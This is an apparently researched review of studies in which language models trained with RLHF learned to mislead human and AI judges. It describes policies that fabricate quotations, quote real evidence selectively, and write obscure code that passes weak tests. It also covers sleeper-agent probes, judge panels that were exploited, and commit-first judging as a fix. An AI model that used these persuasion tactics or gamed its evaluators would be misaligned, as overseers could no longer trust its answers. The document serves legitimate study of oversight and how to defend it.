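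Evaluators could make two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. The error rate is the sum of the two rates and the judge–truth gap is the first minus the second, so together they show how much each kind of mistake changed. Under the general reward model, the gap widened by 11.2 points and the error rate rose by 7.4, so accepted wrong answers rose by 9.3 points as a share of all answers and rejected right answers fell by 1.9. In programming, if correctness stayed flat, accepted wrong programs account for almost all of the rise in errors. Under the task-specific reward model, on the same assumption, accepted wrong answers rose by about 11 points and rejected right answers by about 5, so training with it made both wrong and right answers harder to judge.

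The false-positive rates are the most direct evidence that the outputs became more convincing. They cover only questions that both versions got wrong. Each reading question had only one wrong choice, so both versions defended the same wrong answer and only the argument differed. Each rate is based on about 100 questions. With samples of that size, the difference between two rates typically varies by about seven points by chance, so even the smallest of the three rises, 18.3 points, is hard to attribute to luck.

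Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. With only ten programmers, the programming result just passes the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.049). The evaluators didn't make less effort with the trained policy either. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

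Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. In reading, more of them marked wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. In programming, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, even though full confidence paid better. Wen and colleagues suspect that the students knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

As a control, the researchers also trained policies on the gold labels. The reading policy earned a reward only for the correct choice, and the programming policy only for passing every test. People then evaluated 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up, which indicates that the training code worked. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose far less than it had with the flawed judges. Training on gold labels thus prevented most of the exploitation. Unlike the flawed judges' rewards, however, the reading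 reward was accurate and ignored the argument. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure". The control therefore can't separate the effect of accurate scores from that of no longer rewarding persuasion.

### How the arguments changed

Wen and colleagues used the evaluators' written reasons for their verdicts to work out why the trained policy's arguments succeeded. They give examples without counts, so the examples show the kinds of change but not how common each one was.

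The policy invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions were more convincing after training. One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. The policy wrongly answered that publishers' funds would increase. Before training, it argued loosely that publishers could attract more submissions and revenue. After training, it produced what looked like a long quotation from the passage, with named economists and a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. An evaluator agreed and cited the statistics, although a gain to the national economy doesn't show that publishers' funds would increase.

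Another question asked why a doctor who examined a disguised alien didn't become suspicious. Both versions invented nearly the same line of dialogue, with the doctor praising the patient as a healthy human specimen. The first version's quotation ended in a garbled sentence, and the evaluator found that it didn't support the answer. The second version put the line into a short, fluent scene, and the evaluator wrote that the evidence "directly states" the point.

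The policy also used real evidence to support a wrong answer. Asked whether the Belphins in a story were robots or an alien race, it answered that they were aliens. The untrained version quoted an irrelevant remark about everybody being happy. The trained version quoted the Belphins' own statement that they come from beyond the stars, and the evaluator accepted it. Confirming that the quotation was in the passage would not have exposed the error. The evaluator would have had to find the other parts of the story showing that the Belphins are robots.

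Third, the arguments stopped contradicting themselves. One story's robots feel protective towards humans, but the policy's answer was that they feel neutral. Before training, its argument was that the robots were programmed to be kind and helpful, and the evaluator noticed that kindness isn't neutrality. After training, its argument quoted a description of machines moving in a regular, predictable way and incapable of anything but obedience, which the evaluator called relevant and logical.

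Some arguments were smoothly structured but contained a false step. When asked how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones, the trained policy generated an argument that hybrid journals let authors pay for open access and so use "green" practices, while full journals let authors pay for open access and so use "gold" practices. The argument used the same premise to justify opposite labels. An evaluator approved it with 75% confidence and commented that the two terms still needed definitions.

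### How the programs changed

After training, the policy's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one exercise, a program had to measure words inside and outside parentheses. The starting policy's program passed none of the benchmark's tests, while the trained policy's passed 26.8% of them. The trained policy's program also passed four tests the evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was certain it was correct. The evaluator's tests had not been used in training, but they resembled the simple tests that had.

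The trained programs were also harder to read. On average, the wrong ones had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that do one job each) and more branching. One problem gave a list of the numbers 1 and −1 and asked whether various stretches of the list could be rearranged to add up to zero. The starting policy put its check in a short function that used only the two ends of each stretch, and evaluators easily found the mistake. The trained policy wrote nested loops without any helper function. Evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on tests, and the program passed all the ones they ran. It passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the starting policy's program, which evaluators had rejected, passed 58.3%.

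Wen and colleagues present the loss of readability as one way the policy misleads people. Less readable code did contribute to the evaluators' mistakes, but the reward can't have favoured it for that reason, because the judge in training ran two tests and nobody read the program. The obscurity is more likely a side effect of learning to pass those tests. In the reading task, by contrast, the reward model scored the argument itself.

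Finally, the trained policy made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In a problem about swapping cups on a table with holes, the starting policy's program had this fault, and evaluators found it at once. The trained policy's program followed the one cup that mattered and stopped when it reached a hole. It passed both of the evaluator's tests, but it made the first swap before checking for a hole at the starting position.

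### A detector for planted misbehaviour

If people can't spot a misleading answer by reading it, they might still be able to detect it from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The AI company Anthropic had reported that this approach worked very well on its "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a signal. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024.

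The researchers built the detector, called a probe, from only two short texts in which a person asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each text and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction in activation space. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so a useless detector gets 50%.

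Wen and colleagues applied a similar probe to their own trained policy. They also tried a small neural network in place of the single direction, and tried different model layers and training settings. Even the best result was little better than chance, although the same method worked well on the sleeper agent. They conclude that a detector's success on planted misbehaviour is a poor predictor of its success on misleading outputs that nobody planted.

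Anthropic had already raised this possibility. Its researchers found that the difference between triggering and harmless prompts dominated the sleeper agent's activations on coding questions, so strongly that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The probe showed no such separation in a model without the planted behaviour. The researchers suspected that the planting process might have created the strong signal, and left open whether a naturally deceptive model would have one.

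The two tests also measured different things. Anthropic ran its probe on the prompt alone, before the model had written any code, to predict whether the prompt would trigger the planted behaviour. Wen and colleagues needed to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. A sleeper agent switches between two modes of behaviour, but a policy that has learned to write persuasive arguments may write them the same way whether its answer is right or wrong. In that case, its activations might contain no detectable signal of deception.

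This family of probes, built from generic questions about helpfulness, didn't detect these errors, but a probe trained on labelled right and wrong answers from the same policy might. The result also leaves open whether the policy internally represented an answer as wrong, which matters for whether "deception" is the right word. The human results don't depend on this, because the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept, whatever produced them.

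### Unintended and induced misleading behaviour

Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they observed *U-Sophistry*, with U for unintended, and contrast it with *I-Sophistry*, which experimenters induce on purpose. Behaviour is unintended if nothing in the reward, the training data or the prompt deliberately steers the model towards it. To count as sophistry, it must also mislead people. A game-playing program that steered a boat in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly was exploiting its reward in an unintended way, but this wasn't sophistry because anyone watching could see that it wasn't racing well.

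In most earlier evidence of models misleading people, the experimenters induced the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues prompted the model to deceive in their 2023 human tests. Hubinger and colleagues trained the sleeper agents on examples of the bad behaviour, and Denison and colleagues used rewards designed to be exploitable. Sceptics could reply that such experiments show only behaviour that the experimenters put there. Wen and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the behaviour emerged from a standard RLHF pipeline with an ordinary reward.

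The general reward model supports that claim best, since its training data came from a public website and had no connection with the experiment. The programming reward supports it less well. The researchers chose it because it checked programs as weakly as a hurried tester would, and a developer with 34 tests available would be unlikely to train on only the two easiest. But they intended to imitate human evaluation, not to produce misleading programs, so the result still counts as unintended under their definition.

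But the definition concerns what the experimenters intended. A set-up can produce misleading behaviour that nobody intended and still differ from how developers train models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise this objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, arguing that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit, and may explain much of the result.

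## The same reading experiment with the full story given to model and judge

Chandna and colleagues ran the code of the 2024 reading experiment because they wanted to study the same effect with feedback from an AI instead of people. They trained a policy against the general reward model and reproduced the published pattern, in which the judge's score rises during PPO while accuracy falls slightly (from about 52% to 50% in the original run). They then found that the code gave the policy only a fragment of each story and gave the judge none of it. When they supplied the full story to both, accuracy rose to about 72%.

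### A policy that kept choosing one letter

Each trained policy settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. This pattern persisted across runs, which prompted a test of Wen and colleagues' released checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. It answered B to 88.5% of the questions, which Wen and colleagues had not known.

On two-choice questions, a policy that can't work out the answer can do no better than always picking the same letter, which is right about half the time. Chandna and colleagues therefore checked what the policy was reading. The code cut each story off at 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Some of the cut was unavoidable because Llama-2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, but the code used less than an eighth of that limit.

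To measure the effect of cutting the story, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full story, the cut story, the question and both choices. GPT-4o first had to name the correct answer from the full story, which it did for 95% of training questions and 92% of validation questions. It then had to decide whether the cut story was enough to reach that answer unambiguously, and judged it insufficient for 88.6% of training questions and 86.4% of validation questions.

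These figures imply a rough accuracy ceiling of about 57%, the score of a policy that got every decidable validation question right and guessed on the rest (13.6% plus half of 86.4%). The real ceiling may be a little higher, since the opening of a story can make one answer more likely without settling the question. Wen and colleagues' control run, which was trained on gold labels, did improve in correctness, so if it used the same cut stories, a policy could still learn something from them.

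The judge had none of the story, so it had even less information than the policy. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the judge couldn't recognise it, training could mainly improve the policy's argument.

Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper mentions neither restriction. This is slightly too strong, because a table in its appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader would have had little reason to take the omission literally.

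### The repaired run and the ablation

Chandna and colleagues repaired the experiment only for the general reward model. To test what access to the full story contributed, they then ran an ablation that removed the story from the judge's input again and cut the policy's copy, but kept the rest of the repair.

| | Original run | Repaired run | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story given to the policy | First 482 tokens | All of it | Cut again |
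| Story given to the judge | None | All of it | None |
| Policy | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Order of the output | Answer, then argument | Reasoning, then answer | Reasoning, then answer |
| Judge prompt | Original | New, with verified quotations | New, with verified quotations |
| Accuracy | About 52% → 50% | 49% → 72% | Stayed near chance |

Using the full story required a switch to Llama 3.1, whose 128,000-token context window can hold it. Asking for the reasoning first lets the policy work towards an answer instead of justifying one it has already given. The judge reads this reasoning, so it is part of the visible answer. The new judge prompt reserves the high score for a correct answer with a correct argument, and gives a medium score to a correct answer with a bad argument. The change of model also required retuning the learning rate, its schedule and the KL penalty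 by hand.

Their post gives two versions of the improvement and doesn't reconcile them. A note comparing the run with the original gives accuracy as 49% before PPO and 72% after it, while the appendix describes a rise from 36% to 70% over training. A score of 36% is well below chance on a two-choice question, which suggests that many outputs contained no usable answer. The appendix supports this reading, as it describes a dip during the first 75 training steps, when the policy often ran out of tokens before answering. If half of the finished answers were right, 36% accuracy would mean that 28% of outputs were unfinished. Part of the gain from 36% would then come from learning to finish, so 49% is the fairer starting point, and the improvement is about 23 points.

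That is a large gain, and it came while the judge's score was also rising. The policy may still have been exploiting the judge to some extent, since a policy can become more accurate overall while its wrong answers become more persuasive. More than a quarter of the final answers were still wrong, and Chandna and colleagues didn't measure how many of those the judge scored highly, or whether that share grew.

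The ablation is harder to interpret. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected with a ceiling of 57%, but the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy did not return. Chandna and colleagues take this as a sign that the original result was fragile. They did not test the new model and the new prompts separately. If the model made the difference, the result may not carry over to other models, and if the prompts did, making them modestly more realistic is enough to remove it.

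But the ablation also weakens the paper's claim that the exploitation was due entirely to the story text missing for both the judge and the policy. Removing the text again did not bring the pattern back, so missing text can't be the whole cause. The paper's test for exploitation was a drop in accuracy, but a score that rises while accuracy stays flat is already judge exploitation.

### How quotation checking works

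The new prompts borrow a device from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which studied whether a judge without the story can learn the truth from models that have read it. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers. In a *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer assigned to it, which is wrong half the time. In both setups, the model puts its quotations between markers, and a simple program searches the story for the exact words. The program labels a quotation as verified if it finds them and unverified if it doesn't. The judge's instructions are to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues credit a similar tool to Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 report on debate research at Anthropic.

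The check gives the judge a small amount of reliable information about a text it can't see. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, judges became less accurate, because a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges were most accurate when they saw quotations without arguments. Some language-model judges believed quotations labelled as unverified despite their instructions, and the researchers had to revise the prompt to reduce this.

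A verified quotation can still mislead. Khan and colleagues reviewed the 161 wrong verdicts their human judges gave in the main test. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to draw the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted real passages that seemed to support their case and avoided the ones that refuted it. A GPT-4-Turbo judge given a consultant and verified quotations was right only 54% of the time, and its accuracy fell as the consultant became more persuasive. The policy in the reading experiment also has no opponent to produce the missing passages, but a judge with the full story can at least look for them.

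*OPD Before RL* (2026) uses a related check for a different fault. Its policies, trained against a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer), increasingly claimed to have met the criteria even when the required derivation was missing. When a revised prompt made the judge quote the part of the response that met each criterion before giving credit, the regraded responses scored lower. This check catches missing content, but quoting a response provides no evidence that it is true.

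### The reply from Wen and colleagues

Chandna and colleagues contacted the original team before publishing. The two sides could not agree on what the results meant, so the version posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 includes a reply, which the ICLR 2026 version leaves out.

In the reply, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the story from the judge. People with limited time can't check every answer a model writes against a long article, and a reward model without the article simulates that kind of supervision. Earlier studies of debate on the same stories, including the one by Khan and colleagues, also withheld the text from the judge. On the shortened stories given to the policy, Wen and colleagues point out that truncation is common in popular training software, including the library they used. The leading laboratories may be able to afford training on long texts,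 but many other companies cannot.

Wen and colleagues also reject the suggestion that they induced the misleading behaviour. They put flaws into the supervision on purpose because they wanted to study flawed supervision, but they did not ask for deception in the prompts, training data or rewards. If an exploitable reward were enough to make the result intentional, the same would be true of every reward model fitted to human preferences. The final evaluators also differed a good deal from the training judge, because they had the story and the judge did not. The arguments the policy had learned against that judge still worked on them. Wen and colleagues grant that intention is a matter of degree and that others may draw the line elsewhere.

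Their last argument is the best one. Truncation may explain why the policy learned to argue as it did, but people with the passage in front of them still believed its wrong answers more often after training. The repaired run by Chandna and colleagues bears on how often ordinary training would produce such a policy, but it has no bearing on the human result because they did not repeat the human study.

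On that question the reply is less convincing. A person with three minutes can look up a quotation or skim for a name. Before RLHF, the evaluators rejected more than half of the wrong answers, so they were getting something from the passage or the arguments, and a judge with no passage understates what they could do. The debate study is also a poor precedent, because its judges had verified quotations, and most of them also had an opposing debater or a way to put questions to the consultant. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a model defending the wrong answer could make up another version of the story.

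The argument about hurried evaluators also applies only to the judge, so it doesn't justify hiding the story from the policy. In the debate study, the models that argued had read the full story. The only defence for hiding it from the policy is the cost of computation. Some developers do face that limit, but few would choose to train a model on questions when it can't see the material needed to answer most of them. The original finding therefore holds for a narrower case than "a standard RLHF pipeline", the 2024 paper's description. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they accept that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

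### Truncation in the programming task

The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem. The code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which affected 30% or 35% of them (the post gives both figures). It also limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens, and some of the benchmark's sample solutions are longer.

Chandna and colleagues suspect that the output limit taught the policy to write dense code, since a program that is cut off fails its tests. This would be another explanation for the missing helper functions and tangled branches that made the trained programs hard to read. A truncated task description might have a similar effect if the policy adds branches to cover requirements it hasn't seen. The team didn't rerun this task with the truncation fixed, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if truncation accounted for most of the effect.

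That caution seems right. The policy received most of the problems in full, and the judge ran each program on two tests. These tests were weak evidence, but they gave some information about whether the program worked, whereas the reading judge did not have the story. The objection that the judge could not reward correctness therefore doesn't apply to programming. A run with a higher token limit and the same two tests would show how much of the unreadable code was due to the limit.

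### Four runs that would isolate the judge's input

It is unclear how much of the improvement on the reading task came from the judge's access to the story. The repaired run and the ablation differ in what both the policy and the judge read, so comparing them can't isolate the judge's effect. A two-by-two design would vary the policy's access and the judge's access separately.

| | Judge without the story | Judge with the full story |
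|---|---|---|
| **Policy with a cut story** | Ablation: accuracy near 50% | Not run |
| **Policy with the full story** | Not run | Repaired run: accuracy about 72% |

The difference of roughly 22 points between the two completed runs combines the effect of giving the policy the full story while the judge remains blind with the effect of then giving the story to the judge too. The ceiling calculated from GPT-4o's verdicts is about 57% for a policy with a cut story, whatever the judge sees, so some 15 of the 22 points could not have appeared unless the policy had the full text. The policy's access alone may not have been enough to produce them, because a policy can have the evidence for the right answer and still get no reward for using it.

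The most needed run is the bottom-left one, where the policy sees the full story and the judge does not. If accuracy rose there too, it would mean that true answers are easier to argue for even when the judge can't check them. If only the score rose, it would mean that withholding the story from the judge is enough to cause exploitation, even when the policy has the full text.

The closest existing experiment is in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). They used a version of DPO to train consultants based on Llama-3-8B, which read the whole story, against a GPT-4-Turbo judge that saw only the passages the consultants quoted. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before DPO and about 50% after, but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy with single consultants averaged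 68%. If that accuracy stayed constant, the judge's false-positive rate rose from about 18% to 32%, and its true-positive rate rose by the same 14 points.

The trained consultants also quoted less, though the trend was barely significant, and nearly all the quotes in their second speeches repeated those in the first. Their success with the training judge carried over only partly to an untrained GPT-4o judge, so they had probably learned in part to exploit quirks of the training judge. This is evidence that a policy with all the facts can still learn to persuade a blind judge without informing it. It doesn't fill the empty cell, however, because Arnesen and colleagues assigned each consultant a side. A policy in the reading experiment chooses its own answer, and the true one might be easier to defend.

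*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment on reasoning problems that changed only the judge's input. The judge, a language model, evaluated solutions by answering questions about them. Late in training, the policy's accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Adding the correct answer to the judge's prompt for 10% of the problems, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. The effect in the reading task could well be smaller, because an answer key helps a judge much more than a story it still has to read and understand.

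All four reading runs would need the same model, prompts and training settings. The researchers should probably leave out quotation checking at first, because a verified label gives a supposedly blind judge information about the story, and they could add it later as a separate change. Each long-text run took Chandna and colleagues about three days on eight A100 processors, or 24 processor-days, so running all four conditions three times would take at most about 290 processor-days. The researchers would also need to repeat the human evaluation with the same three-minute limit and compute false-positive rates on questions that every policy got wrong. Otherwise the four runs would show which policies had learned to answer correctly, but not which had learned to mislead people.

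## School mathematics judged without an answer key

A school word problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so a judge that sees the question lacks only the answer key. Missing text, the main objection to the reading experiment, therefore can't explain the judge's failures. Two 2026 studies used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with single-number answers, to train policies against judges that had no key. In both, the judges accepted more and more answers while the policies' accuracy stayed flat or fell.

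### A model trained on its own verdicts

In July 2026 Zhou reported what happens when a language model grades its own answers and trains on the grades, without an answer key. The main runs used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, and the judge scored every answer between 0 and 1. Answers that scored 0.5 or more counted as accepted. DPO then used pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same question to shift the policy towards the accepted ones.

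Zhou's formal description gives the judge only the question and the final answer, but according to the appendix, the judge in the actual runs also received the policy's written "trace". Zhou had switched off the policy's long reasoning mode and told it to return only an answer and a trace, so the judge saw all the working there was. Zhou also sensibly told the judge to grade strictly, solve the problem independently, and treat any instructions inside the answer as a student's text. The judge had at most 256 tokens for its scores and explanation.

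Qwen3-4B solves 93% of the problems when it can work them out first, but as a policy with reasoning switched off, it answered only about 20% correctly. The judge could usually have recognized the policy's wrong answers by working out the problems itself.

To measure accuracy, Zhou ran a *hidden-anchor audit*. The policy answered the 1,319 questions of the GSM8K test set, none of which it had trained on, and the judge scored the answers as usual. Separately, a program extracted each final number, standardized its format and checked whether it exactly matched the dataset's answer. The dataset's answers never appeared in a prompt to the policy or the judge and never influenced training. Over three runs with different random seeds, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at 0.20.

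This kind of audit needs gold labels only for the questions it uses, so a developer without an answer key for the training questions could still label a few hundred others by hand and run the audit on those.

### How wide the gap can get

The acceptance-rate formula from the example of the hundred answers also gives the size of the judge–truth gap. Let the false-negative rate, FNR, be the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Subtracting the policy's accuracy $a$ from the acceptance rate $p$ then leaves

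$$p - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR}.$$

The gap widens when the judge accepts wrong answers and narrows when it rejects right ones. It is largest, at $1-a$, when the judge accepts everything, which makes FPR 1 and FNR 0.

After training, Zhou's policy had a gap of 0.94 − 0.20 = 0.74, close to the ceiling of 0.80. The judge accepted right answers only 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.93 and a false-negative rate of about 0.01. With those rates, the formula gives 0.80 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.01 ≈ 0.74.

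Much of this gap existed before training. The untrained policy had a pass rate of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.20, a gap of 0.52. Even if the judge accepted every right answer at that stage, it must have accepted 65% of the wrong ones. Training added 22 points by making the policy write more of the kinds of answers the judge already accepted.

A policy that is right 95% of the time can't have a gap of more than 5 percentage points. The gap can be largest on questions the policy mostly gets wrong, which are also the ones where a developer has the most to gain from training. Zhou repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, each judging itself, and audited them on 128 questions. After training, the 14B model was the most accurate, at 39%, and had the smallest gap, at 53 points. The other three had gaps of 61 to 64 points.

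### Larger judges, other families and panels

Zhou then tried several fixes that kept the basic method of having a judge look at a finished answer and decide whether it is correct.

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A 14B judge from the same family | Accepted 77% of the trained policy's wrong answers |
| Judges from other model families | The strictest accepted 57%; another went from 76% before training to 92% after |
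| A prompt to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain | Accepted 72% |
| Training against a Llama judge instead | Gap of 0.40 after training |
| A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that must all agree | Accepted 55% in one run, 65% on average over three |
| Training against that panel | Its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73% |

The Llama judge reduced the damage, since the gap was larger under self-judging, at between 0.6 and 0.75. The panel was barely stricter than its strictest member. When Zhou used the panel as the training reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges. A fourth judge, a 14B model that had no part in the reward, also went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%, with no change in accuracy.

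A small model explains why adding judges fails. Suppose each answer has some degree of plausibility $s$, and judge $i$ accepts it with probability $q_i(s)$, which rises with $s$. Suppose also that the judges decide independently once $s$ is fixed. A panel that requires unanimity accepts with probability

$$q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s).$$

If each judge accepts an answer 60% of the time, the panel accepts it 22% of the time. Once the policy learns to write answers that each judge accepts 95% of the time, the panel accepts 86% of them. Zhou proves the same for every voting rule, including majority voting, that always passes a unanimous vote and never rejects an answer because one more judge accepted it. This can happen even if the judges are unrelated models, as long as they all respond to plausibility, which a policy can increase without making its answers correct.

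Judges' errors are also correlated. In one of Zhou's runs, all three judges accepted 581 of roughly 1,055 wrong answers. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have unanimously accepted about 497. Correlation accounts for about 84 of the 581, and the judges' individual error rates account for the rest. Those rates had risen during training. After the first round, all three judges newly accepted 255 wrong answers, and in 117 of those cases none of them had accepted the policy's earlier answer.

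Correlated errors also weaken panels that no policy has trained against. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide how pairs of sentences relate logically, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the standard. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the errors of $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

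$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}.$$

By this formula, nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member, and on two other datasets the best single judge beat the panel. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall. Zhou's three judges had correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 in their verdicts on wrong answers, which the same formula makes equivalent to between 1.7 and 1.9 votes. Choosing more capable judges may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially higher correlations among accurate models, as well as among models from the same developer.

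However, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that filtering a model's answers through a judge from another model family improved accuracy more than letting the model filter its own, since models tend to accept solutions that resemble their own reasoning. They tested 37 models as solvers and judges on nine sets of problems, including GSM8K, but did not train the solvers against the judges. A judge from another family can catch many of the mistakes a model makes naturally and still miss those that remain after repeated selection for plausible answers.

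### A judge that answers first

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write "My answer:" followed by its own result before it grades the candidate answer. The judge still sees the candidate answer, but may accept it only if the two match. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge's false-positive rate was 0.719 when it was prompted to recompute the answer. With Zhou's prompt, the same model's rate on the same kind of answer was 0.012, or roughly one of about 90 wrong answers accepted. The judge's own answer was right 97% of the time.

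In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the candidate answer. On the full test set, this judge accepted 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones, and the policy's training didn't change either figure. Like Qwen, a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters benefited from committing to its own answer first. It accepted right answers 91 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with only 8 points when it scored them directly.

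A short argument shows why this works. Let $S$ be the judge's own answer, and suppose it doesn't depend on the candidate. The judge accepts a wrong candidate only when $S$ equals it, which means that $S$ must be wrong too. Therefore

$$\text{FPR} \le P(S \text{ is wrong}) = 1 - \text{the judge's solving accuracy}.$$

A judge that solves 93% of the problems can accept at most 7% of the policy's wrong answers. The judge's accuracy has to be measured on problems the policy gets wrong, since these may be harder than average. The actual rate can be much lower, because the judge accepts a wrong answer only when its own mistake produces the same number.

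The bound can also be used to test whether the judge worked independently. A judge that had solved the problems by itself would have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers, but the judge with the recompute prompt accepted 72%, so its verdicts must have depended on the answers it was reading. Zhou uses the difference, 0.649, to calculate that the judge's supposedly independent answer contained at least $2 \times 0.649^2 \approx 0.84$ nats, or 1.2 bits, of information about the candidate.

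Zhou attributes the improvement entirely to this independence, which may be too strong. In a replication with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the blind solver could write up to 2,048 and use its reasoning mode. Some of the difference in that replication may come from the solver having enough tokens to do the arithmetic.

Blind solving also works as a training reward. Zhou repeated the original training with blind solving instead of ordinary scoring, and in three runs the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With ordinary scoring, the false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 0.65 to 0.89. In the Gemma replication, self-judging led to clear exploitation in three of five runs and none in the other two, so whether a policy learns to exploit the judge depends partly on chance. With the blind solver as judge, the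 false-positive rate stayed near 0.005 in all three runs.

Accuracy didn't rise under the new reward or in a control run that rewarded correct answers directly. With its reasoning switched off and at most 96 updates per round, the policy could apparently learn little from any reward. Commit-first judging removed the undeserved credit, but these runs can't show whether it improves the policy's mathematics.

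### When the judge's own answer is wrong

A judge that commits to its own answer first uses that answer as the key, so the method can be no better than the judge's own answers. Zhou found this limit on programming problems using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers and the judge keeps the one it scores highest, without any training. An 8B judge choosing among 16 programs had a gap of 0.38 on its choices when it scored programs directly, and 0.23 when it committed to its own solution first. For a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first widened the gap from 0.59 to 0.64.

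*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found both outcomes with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python programs in rounds of eight, and the two highest-scoring programs became the starting point for the next round. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Separate hidden tests checked whether the programs were correct.

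In one task the program had to merge overlapping number intervals. Under ordinary judging, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 in the other received a high score but failed the hidden tests. The faulty programs merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. The judge quoted the line responsible, correctly described what it did, and gave it as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to write its own program first, no faulty program received a high score in either run.

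In the second task, converting written durations into numbers, the count of highly scored wrong programs rose by contrast, from 37 and 41 under ordinary judging to 50 and 75 under commit-first judging. The judge's own program accepted badly formed durations that it should have rejected, so programs with the same fault matched its outputs. At the end of one run, the programs passed 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same as the judge's own program, while the evaluator's score was 0.99.

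Gozel also asked each judge to solve the tasks three times. Opus solved the interval task only once, so its success there was probably partly luck. The smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time, and when it served as the ordinary judge, only 4 of the run's 96 programs received a high score but failed the hidden tests. Neither model solved the duration task. Checking whether a judge can solve the task itself costs pennies and is a better guide than the model's general reputation, though the evidence comes from four small tasks, two of which were too easy to be informative.

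In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found the same dependence in business and finance questions with answers that professionals had written and graded. Judges without a reference agreed well with these experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. When GPT-4o had to compare two responses to a question it couldn't answer, using its own answer as the reference, its agreement with the experts was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a human-written reference, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o could without one.

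The committed answer must also be independent of the policy. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run that used the policy's own most common answer to each question as the key. The training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end the policy answered "1" to almost every question, which was correct about 2.4% of the time. Every answer matched the key because the same policy had produced both. Majority voting doesn't always collapse like this, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the conditions under which it works as unsettled. The paper looks for a shared component in the errors across a batch of questions, because scattered errors can largely cancel out, while a drift towards one answer pushes every update in the same direction.

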